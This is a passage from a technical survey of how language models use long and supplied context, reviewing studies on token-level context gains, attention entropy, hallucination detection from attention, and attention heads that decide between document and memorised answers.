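More than 40 percent of tokens improved in 14 of the 15 settings. Hu and colleagues conclude that a large number of tokens benefit from distant text, but almost as many got worse. Any change in the input is likely to move most probabilities slightly, and even a rise from 0.500 to 0.501 counts as an improvement. A better test would add the same amount of text from an unrelated book and count how many tokens improve.

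Hu and colleagues suggest that greater confidence could also partly explain why longer contexts lower surprisal. As the context grew, the models gave higher probability to their top choice even when it was wrong. When the top choice is right, this extra confidence raises the probability of the actual token even if the model has found nothing relevant in the added text.

As expected, context improved predictions of nouns and adjectives most, and in most cases it improved predictions of function words and punctuation least. The first token of a word usually gained more than the later ones, which the model can predict from the beginning of the word. In "Trocadero", which one model splits into "Tro", "cade" and "ro", most of the uncertainty is in "Tro". Sun and colleagues had found that later tokens also benefit from distant text, but their surprisal is much lower to begin with, so it can't fall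 as far.

Tokens that completed a phrase repeated in the added text tended to gain more from it. Hu and colleagues counted how often the token and the four tokens before it appeared together in the added text, relative to the text the model already had. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.53 with the token's gain. Induction heads could produce this pattern.

The evidence on rarity is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues conclude that the probabilities of rare tokens change more when the context grows but the repeated phrase occurs the same number of times. However, they report a positive correlation, 0.33 to 0.46, between a token's frequency and the size of its change. Taken literally, that means common tokens change more. Even a negative correlation wouldn't show that rare tokens are predicted better, because the measure includes both increases and decreases in probability.

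### When a short stretch is enough

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, asked how little text a model needs to get the next token right. Their minimal context length is the smallest number of most recent tokens with which the model

- ranks the actual next token first, and
- gives it a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the second choice.

They considered only positions where the model met both conditions when given the full text. For each one, they began with the last 32 tokens and added more until the model met the conditions again. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on short documents and on documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens.

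Vakilian and colleagues' main result is that 75 to 80 percent of positions need no more than the last 96 tokens, although their paper also gives a figure of about 80 to 90 percent. They then applied a stricter test that ignores the actual next token. It measures how much local text the model needs to give all possible next tokens nearly the same probabilities as it does with the full text. The table shows how often a short stretch was enough for Llama-3-8B.

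| Text | Local stretch | Enough for the right token | Enough for similar probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

More distant text often changes the model's probabilities without changing its top choice. On government reports, the last 96 tokens were enough to closely reproduce the full set of probabilities in only about a third of cases.

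The figures for news and Wikipedia slightly overstate how well short contexts do. Vakilian and colleagues sampled context lengths evenly up to 1,000 tokens, so about a tenth of the positions had at most 100 tokens before them. At those positions, a 64-token stretch covered most or all of the available text.

Vakilian and colleagues shortened the text by hiding the earlier tokens with an attention mask instead of deleting them, which could also affect the results. If nearby tokens could still carry information from the hidden ones, the nearby text would seem to predict the next token better on its own than it does.

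Vakilian and colleagues found that adjectives and adverbs depended on longer context slightly more often than nouns and verbs, and that the first pieces of words needed no more context than later pieces. Both findings appear to disagree with those of Hu and colleagues, but Vakilian and colleagues kept only correct and confident predictions, which removed many difficult nouns and first pieces from the comparison. They didn't test function words.

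### How both results can hold

The studies by Hu and Vakilian are compatible because they count different events. Suppose more context raises the probability of the right token from 0.60 to 0.63. Hu and colleagues would count this as an improvement of 0.05 nats, while Vakilian and colleagues would count the local text as already enough.

Minimal context length also misses some very large gains. "Okafor" gains 5.99 nats, but Vakilian and colleagues would exclude it from their count because its final probability is only 0.20, too low to be 0.2 ahead of the second choice. Their percentages describe tokens the model can predict confidently, which are likely to be the easier ones.

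A small average gain could come from many small changes in both directions together with a few large gains. Suppose that when the context doubles, the following happens to 1,000 tokens:

- 520 gain 0.05 nats each.
- 440 lose 0.05 nats each.
- 10 gain 2.3 nats each.
- 30 don't change.

The average gain is 0.027 nats. Predictions improve for 53 percent of tokens and get worse for 44 percent. These figures match what Hu and colleagues found for Yi-6B, one of the models they tested, when they doubled its context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The ten large gains account for 23 of the 27 nats gained overall, or 85 percent.

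But the same figures would arise if 530 tokens gained 0.10 nats each, 440 lost 0.06 each and none had a large gain, so the shares and the average can't show how much of the benefit goes to a few tokens. The results on distant repeated tokens and retrieved names suggest that some tokens gain a lot. The reader heads in Mistral-7B also suggest this, because they help at only a small share of positions. Measuring the gain on each token, with unrelated text as a control, would show how much of the benefit comes from the large gains.

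### Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text

If most tokens need only local text, ordinary perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model uses a long document. LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025, calculates perplexity only on tokens that depend on long context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that LongPPL correlates strongly with performance on long-context tasks, whereas several studies found no such correlation for ordinary perplexity.

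Vakilian and colleagues used the same approach to label tokens, with the last 32 tokens as the short context. A token counts as dependent on long context if

log p(token | full context) − log p(token | short context) > 2

log p(token | full context) ≥ −1

The first condition requires the full context to multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4. The second requires a final probability of at least 0.37. In the museum example, "nine" rises from 0.05 to 0.90 and meets both conditions. "Okafor" easily meets the first but fails the second.

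The length of the short context affects which tokens qualify. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) used a short context of about 4,000 tokens and measured the share of qualifying tokens in 30,000 documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The share rose steadily towards the end. This partly reflects the documents' structure, but later tokens also have more distant text available.

LongPPL selects the tokens whose predictions improve most with context, so its scores can't show that the gains are concentrated in a few tokens. Like a needle test, it leaves out the many small effects of earlier pages, but it can use ordinary text without an inserted fact.

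The selected tokens are still useful for improving models. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) compared the confidence of a long-context and a short-context model on each training token, then weighted the tokens in training based on the comparison. Unequal weights improved performance on long-context tasks, and the short-context model could be much smaller than the model being trained.

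Vakilian and colleagues made a similar comparison as the model generated text. When the full context changed the model's predictions enough, they boosted the tokens whose probability was at least 0.05 higher with the full context than with the short one. This raised Qwen2-7B's F1 score on questions about stories from 33.6 to 38.5, so the tokens that distant text makes more likely seem to include many of the words needed for the answer.

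A model can score better on the selected tokens without using distant context better. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) tested a training method that lowered surprisal on such tokens by 0.024 nats at 32,000 tokens, 3.5 times the improvement on all tokens. With everything more than 4,000 tokens back removed, the method still lowered surprisal on the same tokens by 0.009 nats, so almost 40 percent of the original improvement came from better predictions based on the most recent 4,000 tokens.

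## How context use inside the model differs between tokens

Context improves predictions of names, nouns and numbers more than predictions of function words. Yet several studies of the vectors inside models find that function words such as "the" and "to" take in more context than nouns do. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the first concerns the token being predicted and the second mostly concerns tokens already in the input.

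The model uses the vector at each position both to represent the token it has just read and to predict the next one. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring models through their attention, points out that the query at the preceding position produces each token of a response. In the novel's sentence "She gave the sextant to Okafor", the model predicts "Okafor" from the vector at "to", so anything it uses from earlier chapters has to reach "to" first. Attention at "Okafor" itself comes too late to help with that prediction, so the context gain on "Okafor" comes from reading done at "to" or earlier.

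English often puts function words just before content words, so function words may take in so much context partly because the model needs it to predict the noun or name that follows. Researchers studying the same run of a model could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they sort positions by the token just read or by the next token.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped token positions by the token that came next. It read a prediction out of the vector at each layer and recorded the first layer where the model's final choice ranked first. Function words and punctuation reached first place in earlier layers than adjectives, verbs and nouns. At layer 10, the top choice was almost twice as likely to match the final choice when the final choice was a function word or punctuation mark. Some of these early matches may be luck, because common words are safe guesses when a model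 has little information.

### Words that change with their sentence

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, propose a general rule that a word the model has just read absorbs more from its context if it carries little information of its own. They tested this on 800 words in 16 categories: famous and ordinary names of people and places; common and rare object nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs; and prepositions, conjunctions, interjections and pronouns.

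To measure how much information a word carries, they put it into 150 questions with fixed answers, such as whether the word's gender is male or female. They then compared the model's answers for that word with its average answers for all 800:

information gain = average over questions of JS(answers for the word, average answers)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the average answer to a question is 50 percent male and 50 percent female. A word that moves it to 90 and 10 scores 0.10 nats on that question, while a word that moves it to 55 and 45 scores 0.001. This measure describes a word the model reads, whereas surprisal describes a word it has to predict.

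In Llama-3.2-1B, rare words and words with specific meanings generally scored higher. Famous names such as "Newton" scored higher than ordinary first names. The choice of questions may favour names and nouns, since at least 48 of the 150 are questions about people, places or objects, for example which continent something is on.

Cho and colleagues measured absorption by putting each word into the same 128 sentence templates and comparing its 128 vectors at each layer. If the vectors for "Newton" point in nearly the same direction in every sentence, the word has absorbed little context. Words with higher information gain had more similar vectors, as the rule predicts. The pattern held in most layers of ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. It also held when they kept only grammatical sentences, and when they kept only two-token words. The check on two-token words matters because a long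 rare word gets much of its context from its own earlier pieces, which are the same in every sentence.

Two of the ten models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so the need to predict the following noun can't be the only reason function words vary more.

The templates are single sentences, so each word could draw only on nearby context. The experiment doesn't show that "the" gets more information than "sextant" does from a chapter 3,000 tokens back. It also doesn't prove that the model uses the change in a word's vector.

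A smaller patching experiment does test whether the change affects the output. Cho and colleagues put two words in sequence, such as "Newton, he", and saved the vector at the second word. They then inserted it into questions about the second word alone and measured how much the answers changed. They tested names with "he" and "she", nouns with "who" and "which", and nouns with "is" and "are". Matching pairs generally had larger effects, so a noun like "student" changed "who" more than "which". Function words therefore absorb context selectively, depending on which words they could grammatically refer to or agree with.

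Informative words also seem to be the main sources of the context that other words absorb. For each head in Llama-3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream to which its keys and values respond most strongly. The vectors of informative words had larger components along these directions. Heads should therefore attend more to these words and write more to the residual stream when they do. This fits with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that common words have shorter value vectors in BERT.

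### What a function word holds

Vectors that vary across sentences could hold almost anything. Other studies have looked for specific information in them.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text in Wikipedia fragments from the vector at a single token. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, and nouns and adjectives the worst. The result held in the OPT, Phi and Llama families, which all predict text from left to right. It supports the idea that punctuation relays context to later tokens, although successful reconstruction shows only that the vector contains the information, not that later heads retrieve it.

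Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, tested whether a classifier could identify a document's topic from the vectors of different kinds of words. They used 928 abstracts of medical papers, each labelled with one of 15 specialties such as oncology or cardiology. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of an abstract's content words and trained a simple classifier to name the specialty from that average. They did the same with its determiners, pronouns and prepositions.

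Content words revealed the specialty well from the earliest layers, as expected of words like "tumour". Function words were much less informative at first. Around layer 19, both groups improved, function words much more so, and they almost caught up. Each average combines many function words, so a single "the" may hold much less information about the topic than the result suggests.

Vallisa and colleagues ran this test only on ModernBERT and BigBird, two bidirectional encoders in which every token can attend to the text on both sides. In the phrase "the tumour", for example, "the" can attend directly to "tumour". In a model that writes from left to right, "the" can attend only to the text before it. Function words might still pick up the topic in such a model, since most of them in an abstract have plenty of text before them, but the test didn't include any models of this kind.

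Another measure in the same study does cover two left-to-right models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each token, Vallisa and colleagues found its nearest neighbour among the document's other vectors and checked how close the two had been at the first layer. In the middle layers of both models, function words had moved furthest from their original neighbours, while proper nouns mostly kept theirs. In the encoders, function words kept their original neighbours better than other words, even though they were picking up the topic, so a change of neighbours is not a reliable sign of how much context a token has absorbed.

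The idea that function words need more context is older than today's language models. In a translation system, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Self-Attention Networks*, mixed a summary of the context into every query and key:

new query = (1 − λ) · query + λ · context summary

The system learned a value of λ between 0 and 1 for each word. It gave determiners, pronouns, conjunctions and prepositions higher values than nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These values describe how much context influences where a word attends, which is not quite the same as how much context its vector holds.

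### Uncertainty and the spread of attention

It would be convenient if a model read widely whenever it was unsure what to write next, because its uncertainty is easy to compute from its output. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a different group from the one that tested retrieved passages, compared the two directly. They used Qwen models writing solutions to mathematics problems, and measured

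attention entropy = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ ÷ log N

predictive entropy = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

In the first formula, aⱼ is the attention weight on position j, averaged over all heads in one middle layer, and N is the number of positions the token can attend to. The result is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread evenly. In the second formula, pᵥ is the probability that the next token is v.

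Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between the two entropies was −0.19, so either one accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in the other. Li and colleagues also split each solution's tokens into four groups at the median of each entropy. The table gives examples from each group.

| | Attention concentrated | Attention spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **Token easy to predict** | need, number, equation, so, because | simple, possible, divide, minus, part |
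| **Token hard to predict** | Maybe, Wait, Since, First, Then | frac, sqrt, theta, alpha, However |

At "Wait", the model could have continued in many ways, but it attended mainly to a few positions. The word "divide" was easy to predict, but the model's attention was widely spread. The last group contains many fragments of formulas, such as the codes for fractions and square roots.

Li and colleagues then tracked both measures through one solution. Attention entropy was high while the model set up the problem, fell during routine algebra, and often rose again when a result fed into the next step. Predictive entropy peaked where the next token was uncertain, including at an erroneous "e" in "x − 2 = e". They report that the two measures generally peak at different points. This is a single example, but the weak correlation between them across all the tokens supports the same conclusion.

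Predictive entropy and attention entropy also gave different results when used to select training tokens. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest predictive entropy, it averaged 34.35 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, about the same as with all tokens (34.39). When they trained it only on the 20 percent with the highest attention entropy, 5 of 8 runs collapsed.

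Predictive uncertainty is therefore a poor measure of how broadly a model draws on context, at least in mathematical writing. Attention entropy is also imperfect, because it counts the attention sink like any other position. Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 positions. If it puts 90 percent of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly, its attention entropy is about 0.15. If it divides its attention equally among ten useful tokens, the value is 0.33. The first token would appear more selective, although it uses almost none of the context.

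Averaging the heads first creates the opposite problem. If each of the 32 heads in a layer attends to a different single token, every head is perfectly focused, but the effective number of tokens in the average is 32. High entropy in the averaged attention can therefore come from a few unfocused heads or from many focused ones.

The measure of attention concentration also doesn't show how far back a token attends. Tokens with concentrated attention attended slightly further back on average than tokens with spread-out attention. The measure doesn't separate attention to the problem statement from attention to the model's own working, so it can't show how much a token relies on supplied text.

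### Attention to a supplied document during writing

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did separate the supplied text from the model's own. They wanted to detect cases where a model has the right facts in front of it but writes something the document doesn't support. For each head, at each generated token, they computed

lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average attention weight per token of the supplied text, and A(new) is the same average over the tokens the model has written so far.

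Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its judgments agreed with human ones in 97 percent of a sample of 70 summaries. They then averaged each head's ratio over a passage and trained a simple classifier on the averages from all 1,024 heads.

The classifier worked about as well as one trained on the model's full internal vectors. Its scores below are AUROC, the chance that it ranks a supported passage above an unsupported one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

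| Trained on | Tested on | Marked passages | Stretches of 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Summaries | 85.3% | 66.1% |
| Summaries | Questions | 82.0% | 66.0% |

Attention to the document thus carries information about whether the model is sticking to it. In another test, the model wrote eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one the classifier rated best. This raised the share of correct summaries on another news dataset from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. The test selected among continuations without changing the attention weights, so it doesn't show that more attention to the document would have prevented the errors.

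The lookback ratio is less suitable for comparing one token with the next. At the first token of a response, the model has written nothing, and *LEMON* sets A(new) to zero there. The ratio is then 1 for any head that attends to the document at all. By the second token, a head that puts 90 percent of its attention on a 1,000-token document and 10 percent on the one token written so far has a ratio of

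0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.009

The ratio drops from 1 to below 0.01 even though the head still gives the document nine tenths of its attention, so a peak at the start of an answer would be uninformative. The supplied text also includes the first token, so an attention sink there can inflate the ratio. A classifier that weights each head separately may learn to correct for this, but a plot of the raw ratio would be misleading.

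### Names, numbers and the start of an answer

A model probably relies on a document most when it is about to write a name or number it can't get elsewhere. The large context gains for such words support this, as do the larger gains for the first piece of a word. But context gain doesn't show when the model read the document.

Chuang and colleagues average over whole passages, so their results don't show whether context use differs between types of word. A supported passage might differ from an unsupported one at every token, or only at one key name. The lower scores on 8-token stretches don't resolve this either, because a stretch counts as unsupported if any part of it is, so it can still include supported tokens. Different retrieval heads become active as the model copies a string, which shows that reading from the context changes from token to token, but the string tested contained no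 ordinary words for comparison.

In Oskin's needle test, Mistral-7B retrieved much of the information it needed several tokens before the answer. An answer's first token can therefore depend entirely on a document that receives little attention when the model generates that token.

A direct test would block attention to the document from one token position at a time and measure how much the probability of the next token falls. Comparing these drops before names, numbers and function words would show where attending directly to the document matters most. This test would not capture the effect of document information already stored at earlier positions, so a second run would need to block attention from those positions too.

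## When a document contradicts the model's memory

When a document agrees with the model's parametric knowledge, as in the Louvre example, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model used. The standard conflict experiment avoids this problem by using a false document. The prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about the capital of France. The answer "Rome" comes from the text, and "Paris" comes from parametric knowledge. Experimenters first check that the model's parametric knowledge includes the real capital, because otherwise there is no conflict.

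The model's answer shows only which source had the greater effect on it. A model that answers "Paris" from memory may have used many attention heads to read "Rome" from the document and still given "Paris" a slightly higher score.

### Context heads and memory heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave an early account in which some attention heads supply the remembered answer and others supply the answer in the prompt. They first disabled whole attention and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. The feed-forward blocks mattered mainly in the early layers, while the last token depended on attention in the middle and late layers. They then blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. In the early and middle layers, the last token depended on attention to the question, first to the relation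 ("capital") and then to the country. In later layers, it depended on attention to the false sentence.

When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely. Presumably, earlier layers had added "Paris" to the vector at "France", and the last token retrieved it from there. A head that attends to a document can therefore retrieve something the model already knew, so the amount of attention on the document can't be used to tell whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory.

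To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output:

importance = average of |head's output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output|

memory score = importance with "Paris" as the target − importance with "Rome" as the target

The memory score uses prompts where the model answered from memory. The context score reverses the subtraction and uses prompts where the model followed the text. The researchers called the top 5 percent of heads on each score memory heads and context heads, which makes 60 of each in GPT-2 XL, mostly in the middle and late layers. Because they chose the cutoff, these counts don't show how many heads contribute to either answer.

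For their removal experiments, they also ranked heads by path patching. This replaces one head's output with its output from a prompt that has an unknown word in place of "Rome", and holds every other head fixed so that backup heads can't respond. They then zeroed the heads that most opposed the desired answer, using separate test questions to choose how many to zero. The table shows the percentage of answers from memory, followed by the percentage from the text.

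| Intervention | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 / 40.8 | 46.3 / 53.7 |
| Favour memory, heads chosen by gradient | 72.4 / 9.8 | 81.0 / 5.8 |
| Favour memory, heads chosen by patching | 97.9 / 0.6 | 98.1 / 1.2 |
| Favour text, heads chosen by gradient | 44.4 / 49.0 | 23.6 / 63.2 |
| Favour text, heads chosen by patching | 27.5 / 68.9 | 1.6 / 97.4 |
| Favour text, by instruction | 9.3 / 87.5 | 3.2 / 96.6 |

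Removing heads chosen by patching worked much better than removing heads chosen by gradient. When gradient-chosen heads were removed to favour memory, GPT-2 XL gave neither the remembered answer nor the one in the text 18 percent of the time, so the removal probably damaged other functions too. Instructing the model to use the text worked better than removing heads in GPT-2 XL and about as well in Llama-2-7B. But when Jin and colleagues instructed GPT-2 XL to use its memory, the share of remembered answers fell from 59.2 to 12.5 percent.

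The heads that Jin and colleagues found using questions about capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents, though to different degrees across models. For continents, removing the heads that opposed memory raised the share of answers from memory from 30.9 to 90.5 percent in Llama-2-7B, but only from 41.5 to 53.1 percent in GPT-2 XL. The researchers didn't test how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

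When the two answers have similar scores, these removals can change the answer even if both sources depend on many heads. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.1 to the score for "Paris", for a total of 10, and "Rome" has a score of 9.5. Removing six heads lowers "Paris" to 9.4, and the model switches to "Rome", even though those six heads supplied only 6% of the score for "Paris".

### Scoring answers that a document doesn't support

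Models also contradict correct documents, or add claims that the documents don't support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain these errors with two scores.

Each attention head has an external context score at each token of the answer. The score is the cosine between the final-layer vector at that token and the average final-layer vector of the 10% of document tokens that get the most attention from the head.

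The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the next-token prediction. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions read from the residual stream just before and just after the layer.

Sun and colleagues averaged both scores over each answer that Llama-2-7B-chat gave on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported claims. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher for supported answers. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher for unsupported answers. They conclude that unsupported claims arise when late feed-forward layers add too much parametric knowledge and the model loses what its copying heads retrieved.

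The evidence for copying heads comes from comparing attention heads. Heads that copy more tended to have larger differences between supported and unsupported answers (correlation 0.41), and their scores tended to track the labels more closely (correlation 0.46). Copying therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation between heads.

The score can't establish that nearly every head uses the document less when the model makes something up, although the figure of 1,006 heads suggests it. A head affects the score only by determining which document tokens enter the average, since the vector at the current token is the same for all heads. Supported answers resemble the document more, so a head that selected document tokens at random would probably also score higher on them. The parametric knowledge score has a similar weakness, because a feed-forward layer may change the prediction by processing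 information that a head fetched from the document.

An intervention gives better evidence. Adding noise to the attention of the copying heads changed the model's loss on supported answers more than adding noise to other heads did, and amplifying the selected feed-forward layers had a larger effect than amplifying others. These components therefore matter when the model writes a supported answer. The test used only supported answers, so it doesn't show that these components also cause unsupported ones.

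Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) later reproduced only part of this account in *InterpDetect*. They calculated both scores for Qwen3-0.6b on questions about financial reports. Unsupported answers again had lower external context scores and higher parametric knowledge scores in late layers. But Tan and colleagues found no link to copying heads, so they used all 448 heads.

They then trained a classifier on Qwen's scores and applied it to answers from GPT-4.1 mini. It detected unsupported ones about as well as it did among Qwen's own answers, with F1 scores of 75.4 and 74.7 percent. The classifier's input scores came from running Qwen on the finished text, so they can't show what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini as it wrote. They must at least partly measure how well an answer matches the document, which is useful for detecting errors but weak evidence about which components caused them.

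### In-context heads and parametric heads

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, separated the two sources by attribution. Their method starts from the score of the model's answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it. For each head they calculated

difference = average contribution to false answers taken from a document − average contribution to correct answers given without a document

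The 100 heads with the highest differences are in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are parametric heads. Each group is about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the researchers chose that size, as with Jin's 5 percent.

Disabling 20 in-context heads lowered accuracy on questions that came with documents about as much as disabling 100 retrieval heads selected using Wu's score. Disabling random heads had almost no effect. Disabling the parametric heads made the model follow false documents slightly more often.

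Disabling the in-context heads also made the model worse at answering without a document, probably because the model still has to process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore identified two kinds of specialised heads, most of them among the highest-scoring in-context heads. Task heads respond mainly to the question and contribute most in the middle layers. Retrieval heads respond mainly to the answer in the document and contribute most in later layers.

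The researchers tested each group of heads differently. For the retrieval heads, they hid a poem's title in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it, to see whether the model would copy the title. For the task heads, they saved the heads' outputs from a prompt with a question, inserted them into a run on another person's biography with no question, and checked whether the model answered the missing question. For the parametric heads, they inserted the heads' outputs from a prompt about one person, such as Albert Einstein, into a question about someone else, and checked whether the model gave Einstein's details. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the expected answer, followed by the percentage with random heads.

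| Model | Task heads | Parametric heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 / 18.0 | 38.8 / 6.7 | 93.5 / 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.5 / 9.5 | 44.0 / 13.0 | 97.0 / 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.0 / 7.5 | 34.8 / 6.8 | 87.4 / 3.9 |

The selected heads can clearly carry out these functions. The parametric heads transferred the right fact less than half the time, perhaps because feed-forward layers supply much of what a model remembers. Forcing retrieval heads to attend to a title can make the model copy it, but this doesn't show that they are the only heads that read the document when nobody intervenes.

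### Heads that switch roles

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports that a slightly stronger or weaker conflict can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse, according to the summary in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). Intervening on a single head may therefore fail to steer a model reliably. The effects of several interventions also don't necessarily add up, as with the two redundant heads in the museum example.

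A head could switch roles between prompts while performing the same operation. Suppose it always attends to "France" in the question and passes on whatever city earlier layers have stored there. It would count as a memory head when that city is "Paris", recalled from the weights, and as a context head when it is "Rome", taken from the false sentence.

### Other models, wording and topics

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. The prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model can continue with "Google", from the prompt, or "Apple", from memory. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, the replication confirmed that a few attention heads in late layers largely determine which word the model outputs.

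Some of these heads favour the true answer by lowering the score of the false one, much like the negative heads in GPT-2. When Dotsinski and colleagues increased two heads' attention to the false answer in the text fivefold, the share of true answers in GPT-2 small rose from 5 to 46 percent.

The result was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. One head strongly supported the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. Disabling the first head, or increasing fivefold the attention of the two heads that most strongly supported the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that this model's heads may be less specialised, or that their method may have missed the important ones. The method measures each head's direct contribution to the final scores, which may be unreliable in larger models.

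Wording mattered as much as the intervention on heads. The original prompts repeat a sentence, which encourages copying. When the researchers replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 49.8 percent of cases, without any change to its heads. Adding the intervention raised this to a reported 94 percent, but that figure excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, for which the model now gave neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt. Across all prompts, the figure was 64 percent. The intervention prevented copying more often than it restored the true answer.

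The original result also looked more general than it was because more than half of the prompts concerned cars or computers. After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. Many product names contain the true answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can complete the Honda prompt by copying "Honda" from the product's name, so the experiment may compare two kinds of copying instead of comparing copying with memory.

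### What tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how 31 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, handle false statements about capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often (rank correlation 0.53), partly because small models know less. In the questions about books, none of the GPT-2 models, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, could name the books' authors, so they had no remembered answer that could conflict with the text.

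The other influences depended heavily on the model:

- In 17 of the 31 models, remembered answers were more common for countries whose names appear more often in ordinary text. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, this made no difference.
- Training a base model to follow instructions raised the share of remembered capitals by 41 percentage points in the Ministral-3 family. In Qwen3, post-training lowered it by 10.
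- Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers from the text in Pythia-2.8B from 29 to 93 percent. In the 3-billion-parameter base model of Ministral-3, it lowered that share by 39 points.

Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that supported the same claim made all 31 models follow the text more often, by a median of 19 points. No other change had the same effect in every model.

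The wording of the question had the largest effect. With a question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. With the same false statement but a prompt ending in "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the remembered capital 95 percent of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues used plain text without chat formatting for all models, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary chat use. But they show that a model's tendency to follow the text can change with the wording, and a list of heads found with one wording may not explain the model's answers with another.

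### One direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of a model that controls whether it answers from the context or from memory. Their prompts contained a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples until it followed the instruction reliably. They counted a pair of answers as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer when told to use the context and the remembered answer when told to ignore it.

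They then used activation patching on two prompts that differed only in the instruction. Replacing the attention outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

Next they searched for a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16. They took the last token's vector from one prompt, replaced its component along u with the component from the other prompt, and adjusted u until this switched the answer as often as possible. The model's weights stayed fixed. With u scaled to length 1, they could then control the model by setting that component to a chosen value c:

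new vector = old vector − (u · old vector) u + c u

Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the text, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. The rest of the vector, which has thousands of dimensions, doesn't change. When the prompts had no instructions, setting c this way gave correct pairs 83 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the fine-tuned model with instructions.

The same direction worked in models that Minder and colleagues had not fine-tuned for the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 73 percent, far better than it did with written instructions. The base model, given ten examples in the prompt, did even better than the fine-tuned model when steered the same way. Without examples it scored zero, because it hadn't learned to follow instructions or answer in the expected form. The direction was also relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model,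 perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the model where the researchers found the direction.

The transfer suggests that fine-tuning used something the model already had. Minder and colleagues also found that the better a version of the model did on the task, the more clearly this component's values differed between the two instructions (correlation 0.908). They repeated the search in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and found comparable directions. However, the search looked for one direction in one layer, so it shows that a single direction is enough to control the answer but doesn't rule out others.

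The control works best when the passage states the answer outright. The model does less well when it has to use a false statement from the passage in a further calculation, such as working out (5 + 1) ÷ 2 given a passage stating that 5 + 1 = 8.

### One switch and many readers

A single direction can select whether the model answers from the document or from memory, even if many heads read the document. The same value of c works for Rome, London or any other false capital, so the direction doesn't contain the answer, and other parts of the model have to supply the city.

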